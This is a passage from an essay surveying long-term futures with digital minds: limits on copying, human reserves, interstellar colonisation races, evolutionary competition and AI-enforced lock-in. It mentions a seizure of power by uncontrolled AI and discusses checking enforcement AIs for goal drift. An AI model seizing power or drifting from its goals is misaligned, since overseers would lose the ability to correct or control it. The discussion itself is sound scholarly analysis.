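If the copies also had to divide one vote, each would have almost no say in the laws that governed it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary digital mind who thinks much as an ordinary adult does but cannot vote, own property or make contracts. She has the same interest in political participation as a human, so excluding her seems to wrong her, and giving her a thousandth of a vote would barely change that. But if each copy had a full vote, Daniel could win elections by copying himself. It might be fairer to give new copies full votes but limit how many anyone can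 make.

People could also get around a rule about lineages. Daniel might alter each copy slightly and call it a new mind, or Mei might design a thousand minds from scratch. The law could count every new mind against its maker's share, but then each mind Mei designed would have to live on whatever she could spare. The post *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that Bostrom and Shulman try to adapt the spirit of human rights to a world where the basic categories of human rights no longer fit. "Lineage" may be such a category, since minds that can merge may belong to several lineages at once.

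A limit on copying protects both Ruth and the copies, because it keeps the number of minds too low to make anyone poor. The limit has to apply to the whole lineage. If one mind could make nine copies and each copy could make nine more, there would be 91 minds after two rounds and 820 after three. Illegal copies are the worst problem. Deleting them would kill minds that had done nothing wrong, but giving them full shares would reward whoever made them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest the law might limit the copies' political power even if they have the same moral status as everyone else. That would make illegal copying less useful for winning elections, though it would still punish the copies for their maker's crime.

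Under an endowment rule, a mind may make only as many copies as it can provide for. In the example, the original's share could support 239 minds, so it would have to stop on the eighth day. This protects the humans and keeps the copies from starving. For the rule to work, digital minds would need a right to own property. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a right could prevent great injustices, but they warn that some rights could also make it easier for digital minds to take power. A lineage that grew rich could afford more copies and, if each copy had a vote, would gain more votes. The rule is also much harsher on ordinary parents than on anyone with a baby machine. Applied to humans today, it would forbid many poor people from having children.

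These remedies all assume that people know which minds have a claim. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a mind might have a claim even if it feels nothing. They start from Rawls's idea that a person is anyone with a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. They think AI systems could in principle have both abilities without being conscious, though no current system does. On this view, showing that the designed mind felt nothing would not be enough to deny it a share. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would not simply give artificial persons the same rights as humans, because the two differ too much in what makes them the same person over time, what they need to survive and why they cooperate.

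A reserve for unmodified humans would protect Ruth no matter how many other minds there were. It would be a fairer version of Bernal's human zoo if the people living there knew about it and could leave. In the example, half the supply would give each of the 1,000 humans just enough to live on, and the copies would share the rest. Someone who believes in equal shares could object that humans get special treatment merely for being human. Shulman and Bostrom reply that societies already protect groups that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

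A protected human share would be safer if most digital minds wanted to preserve it, and Shulman and Bostrom consider designing them that way. They think this differs from engineering a human child to be obedient, because a digital mind has no natural default motives and programmers have to give it some. Programmers might also be able to do this without creating the guilt or inner conflict that such a child could suffer. Nozick's rule would forbid a mind whose greatest wish was to serve Ruth, but might allow one that believed in keeping agreements, even if Ruth benefited from that belief.

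The people running the reserve would also have to decide who counted as unmodified. Ruth has presumably had vaccines and might one day accept a treatment that kept her healthy to 170. If an implant to prevent dementia also gave her granddaughter a perfect memory, a strict rule would make the granddaughter leave the family's land, while a looser one might eventually let in people who were hardly human.

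## Models of competition that no one controls

A reserve for Ruth would protect her only as long as someone could enforce its borders. Limits on copying, a right to leave, or a bargain over distant galaxies would also need enforcement. Even if nearly everyone kept such an agreement, a few who ignored it might grow faster, and in time their descendants could hold most of the resources. Several writers have modelled how this might happen and what it would take to prevent it.

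### Hanson's wave of settlers

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked how settlers would behave once colonisation had been spreading through space for a very long time. He assumed that nothing can travel faster than light, technology has stopped improving, and settlers want different things. Each colony makes its own decisions. Nobody can enforce property rights over an unoccupied star, so it goes to whoever lands first.

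In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds. Most of them die on the way, for instance by hitting dust. The average number of seeds that a colony delivers to the next region is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is what the colony has left to spend after building a launcher, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive the flight. Suppose a colony saves 3,000 units, each seed costs 3, and one in 500 survives. The colony launches 1,000 seeds and two arrive. But some settlers could launch earlier, when they had saved only 1,500 units, and one of their 500 seeds would still arrive. They would pull ahead of the others and become the new front. This keeps happening until *G* at the front has fallen to 1, so that on average only one of all the seeds from each colony survives.

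Hanson concluded that settlers at the front would mainly value whatever kept them there. He compared them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. If settlers who fell behind kept their ancestors' preferences, they would hurry after the front instead of building a lasting civilisation. The model doesn't require anyone to dislike forests or music, because settlers who stop to enjoy them fall behind the front.

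Hanson listed several things he had left out, including coordination between colonies, changes in the values of those who fall behind, and later waves of settlers with different interests. The later waves could matter a great deal. Hanson calculated that a second wave moving at less than 79% of the speed of the first would reach less than half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. But even a much smaller region could hold a huge number of settlers who were happy to live on the resources the first wave had left behind.

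### Settlers who can wait

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the paper on sharing the world with digital minds, replied on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagined two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Locusts care only about expansion. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, but they are patient, so they expand almost as fast as the Locusts and begin creating those lives only after reaching the most distant galaxies they can.

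The Eudaimonians' values would hardly slow them down. A probe already needs vast amounts of data to navigate and build copies of itself, and instructions to create happy lives later might add a billionth to the total. Shulman guessed that this could slow the journey by as little as a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and luck with dust and the distances between stars would matter far more. The Locusts would eventually win in an endless universe, but the real universe is expanding, which puts most galaxies permanently out of reach and ends the race before so small a difference adds up. Computers can also compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, so a probe's values need not drift.

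A commenter, apparently Hanson, agreed that this could work if patient settlers controlled a large part of the frontier at the start, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reader worried that if failed probes felt something like starvation, the race could cause more misery than the later happiness would make up for. Shulman answered that a probe would consist mostly of fuel, shielding and machinery, with little room for computation. That would reduce the total suffering, but nearly every seed at the front dies in Hanson's model, so whether seeds could feel would still matter a good deal.

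*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) gives another reason to doubt Hanson's result. Hanson's settlers make short hops, which allows many generations of selection. A civilisation could instead aim probes at distant galaxies, which would take so few generations that selection would have little time to change anyone's values. The outcome would then depend on who starts with more resources. If two groups can see each other's plans, the richer one sends probes to all the same places and uses its extra energy to get there first. Sandberg assumes that nobody would then invade, because the defenders could destroy their resources rather than surrender them.

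If Daniel owned 51% of the energy and Ruth's allies 49%, he might therefore end up with nearly every galaxy rather than 51% of them. The weaker side's best chance might be to launch early and in secret, although faster probes launched later could overtake its own. Over a billion light years, a gain in speed of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. A peaceful division of the galaxies would be much easier to agree on before anyone launched.

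### Civilisations that stay at home

Advanced minds might not want to expand across the galaxies. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008) describes two extreme kinds of advanced civilisation. An "empire-state" spreads from star to star and keeps adding resources and inhabitants. A "city-state" stays in its home system, and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, and tries to use what it has as efficiently as possible. Ćirković thinks the city-state is a better guide to what advanced civilisations are like.

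His main argument is about motives. He says people who expect minds to leave biology behind often assume that these minds will keep the biological urge to fill every available space. Natural selection produced that urge in creatures that had genes to pass on and rivals to keep out. Uploaded minds would have no genes, no infants to protect and no hunting ground to defend. They could also reshape a virtual world far more easily than a planet.

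A compact civilisation would have practical advantages too. Messages take years to travel between stars, so a large empire would be slow and hard to run. A civilisation that needed more energy could find it nearby. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković estimates that the gravity of a burnt-out star holds at least ten times as much. Conquest also requires large armed forces, which rulers may turn on their own citizens, and settlers might destroy whatever already lived on the planets they took. Ćirković calls Hanson's scenario almost a *reductio ad absurdum* of expansion, since a civilisation able to foresee such waste would have every reason to avoid it.

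But foreseeing it is not enough if others can go ahead anyway. In a message to a mailing list, Hanson (2003) had objected to a similar proposal by the researcher Robert Bradbury. He argued that without unified control over the universe, nobody can take over evolution for long, and the preferences that last are those that lead to the most descendants. This does not require genes, since one copy of Daniel that liked to travel and multiply would be enough. Ćirković is probably right that most advanced minds could lose the urge to expand, but his conclusion holds only if nearly all of them lose it or those that do restrain the rest. He mentions a suggestion that efficient city-states might contain would-be empires, but civilisations that prefer not to expand would then have to cooperate a good deal and act far from home.

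He also points out that astronomers see no galactic empires, although many planets are much older than the Earth. This fits his view, but it fits others equally well, such as the view that intelligent life is extremely rare. Hanson thought a wave of settlers might have passed by long ago and missed the solar system, in which case astronomers should eventually see a wall of activity in the distance. Ćirković accepts that the astronomical evidence is inconclusive and that his argument from human history is the weakest. City-states have far outnumbered empires, as he says, but empires absorbed many of them.

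### What competition could remove

Competition could transform even minds that stay on Earth. In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom described two ways technology could keep improving while everything people value disappeared. In the first, uploaded minds become more productive by replacing parts of themselves with standard modules that they buy or rent. A firm might use one module for arithmetic and another for planning, without needing a whole person to connect them. The economy could keep growing even if no whole minds remained to enjoy it.

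In the second, minds stay conscious but give up everything except work. Humour, love, games, art and conversation helped human ancestors survive and find partners, but they may not help a digital worker. Suppose a million minds share an economy, and 1,000 of them do nothing but work and copy themselves, so their numbers grow by 2% a year. The rest spend some of their income on music and friends, and their numbers grow by 1%. The two groups are equal in number after about 700 years, and after 1,400 years those who spend on music and friends are one in a thousand.

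Some enjoyable activities might survive because they are demanding and so show off a mind's abilities, as a peacock's tail shows off its health. Bostrom doubted that anyone could rely on this. Minds might find better ways to check one another's abilities, and demanding displays need not be enjoyable or beautiful. The music lovers could also copy Shulman's Eudaimonians by working now and enjoying themselves later, but if the competition never ended, they would never get to enjoy the music.

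Bostrom thought the only remedy, under some conditions, might be a worldwide policy that changed which traits selection favoured. For example, a tax on minds that did nothing but work could fund the things that made life worth living. It would have to apply everywhere, because any place without the tax would grow faster. His two scenarios show what could happen if selection favoured minds without consciousness or joy, but he had no way to estimate whether it would. It might not, since consciousness may be necessary for clever planning and a worker with friends may do a better job.

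### How farming replaced foraging

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi treats these scenarios as examples of something that has already happened. Almost no one would have chosen an evolutionary future, but Assadi notes that it need not be bad. A compromise that disappoints everybody does not count as one, because the parties chose it. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election, does not count either.

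Farming is the main historical example. It feeds more people per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, since nobody chose it. A band of foragers could not have stopped it even by persuading all their neighbours not to farm, because other farmers would have arrived later.

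The example also shows how hard it is to judge such a future in advance. The descendants of those farmers built hospitals and wrote novels, and most people today would not go back. Assadi suggests that digital minds under competition might come to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Pearce could welcome the first change, but either change would make them more productive, so competition alone would not ensure that they were happy.

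Technology now changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to it. This could explain why many wasteful practices survive in modern societies, even if competition is as strong as these writers think. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. If technological progress slowed, the best-adapted institutions would have time to spread. If there is a limit to the wealth that fixed resources can produce, average incomes would also have to stop rising at some point, and a growing population could then bring most people back to bare survival.

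### Three ways to stop the competition

Assadi thinks humanity could avoid an evolutionary future in three ways. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but lead to an outcome nobody wants. Independent powers could instead agree to enforce such a ban together. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its rivals and live as it liked.

A world government might come about through agreement or conquest. Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1% to about 15% with the industrial revolution, and Assadi notes that a similar jump from 15% might leave one country with nearly everything. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time the Earth can support life.

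Cooperation without a ruler has sometimes worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in the Turkish town of Alanya limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places. They drew lots, then moved along by one place each day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. They needed no outside authority, because each fisher had a reason to watch for anybody in the wrong place. Ruth and Daniel might find it much harder to monitor a computer. They could build a robot together to enforce their treaty, but each would fear that the other had tampered with it. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked legitimate to expert judges but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program passed objects containing very little nuclear material.

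A strong defence would not require cooperation. Foragers on the remote Andaman Islands kept their way of life for so long partly because farmers could not reach them. Distance might protect star systems in the same way, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Shulman's patient settlers depend on this kind of safety because they must eventually stop competing without losing what they have claimed.

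Assadi combines the three conditions to find the lowest probability that someone could consistently give to an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Suppose each condition has a 70% chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed. The product is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%. Other values give very different results:

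| Chance that each condition fails | Lowest probability of an evolutionary future |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 34.3% |
| 90% | 72.9% |

The product is a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still let competition continue, or might collapse later. It could be lower if an evolutionary future is not inevitable, because competition might happen to produce a future that people would have chosen anyway, or technology might keep changing too fast for selection to produce a stable outcome. If there were only an 80% chance of an evolutionary future when all three conditions failed, the bound would drop from 34% to 27%. Assadi's formula also leaves out extinction and a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI. Allowing a 10% chance that one of these happens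 first would reduce 34% to about 31%.

These numbers are guesses, and the three conditions are not independent. The distrust that prevented a world government would probably prevent a treaty too, so the second 70% may be too low. The calculation does show what someone has to believe to dismiss the danger. To put the risk below 1% while giving all three conditions the same chance of failing, they would have to put that chance at only about one in five.

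### The price of control

Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton could coordinate everyone, and Bostrom argues that it might solve problems that a world of many independent powers could not, though he says it could also be bad. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns of a worldwide totalitarian state. Its subjects would have no other country to compare it with, and it could stop all progress without falling behind anyone. Such a state might last longer than past tyrannies because its rulers could easily follow the rule "avoid all change".

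MacAskill explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) how AI could make an arrangement last. A dominant power could write a constitution, train an AI system to understand it and aim to enforce it, and make every police and military robot obey that system. It could also store copies of the system in many places. As the working version learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that the working version still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's machines well enough to trust them.

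A constitution like this could protect Ruth's reserve for millions of years, but it could also preserve a mistake. If the neighbours wrote it while Ruth still believed that Daniel's copies felt nothing, it might allow her to cut their power whenever she liked, and the AI would keep enforcing that rule even after she learned she was wrong. They could allow amendments, but giving every mind a vote would put Daniel's copies in control, and giving Ruth a veto would let her block every change.

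Values might also last because the people who hold them survive. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the government, police and army with the copies. A believer could alter her own brain so that no evidence would make her doubt her religion. Parents and engineers could design the next generation to share their opinions, which would remove one of the ways societies have corrected themselves. A dictator who designed his subjects would not need to watch them, because they would sincerely support him.

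MacAskill borrows a definition on which lock-in happens when some event makes a much smaller range of outcomes likely, so a society can still change after lock-in. The first division of the galaxies could be such an event. If defence is easy, the first owners could keep their galaxies indefinitely, so it would matter a great deal whether galaxies went to the first to arrive, to the highest bidder, or to everyone in equal shares. Strong defence therefore prevents the competition that Hanson describes, but it also protects an unjust division and any cruelty within the owners' borders.

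A government might not need all this technology at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who are secure for ten years use the time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and then for forty. This works only if they become more secure at each step. If they had a constant 5% chance of losing power in each period, they would have about a 60% chance of lasting through ten periods, and would almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk started at 5% and halved each period, they would have about a 90% chance of never falling.

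History gives plenty of evidence that leaders would try. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. There is much less evidence that leaders could succeed forever, since every empire so far has fallen or changed. MacAskill replies that death, rebellion, rivals and new inventions caused most of this change, and that advanced technology could remove all of these causes. His argument depends on AI systems keeping their original goals and sensibly applying an old text to situations its writers never imagined. It also leaves out aliens, which even a stable world government might one day meet, and competition could then restart.

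MacAskill isn't confident that any of these events will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough that events this century could remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be. That would leave little time for a long reflection before some choices became permanent. Assadi suggests that people who want to prevent an evolutionary future may do better to promote cooperation between independent powers than to promote a world government. They could also make their agreements temporary. The neighbours might let an AI enforce limits on copying for fifty years and then decide whether to renew them. Daniel would have little reason to renew if he had become far stronger than Ruth, so the limits would have to keep the two neighbours roughly equal in power until then.
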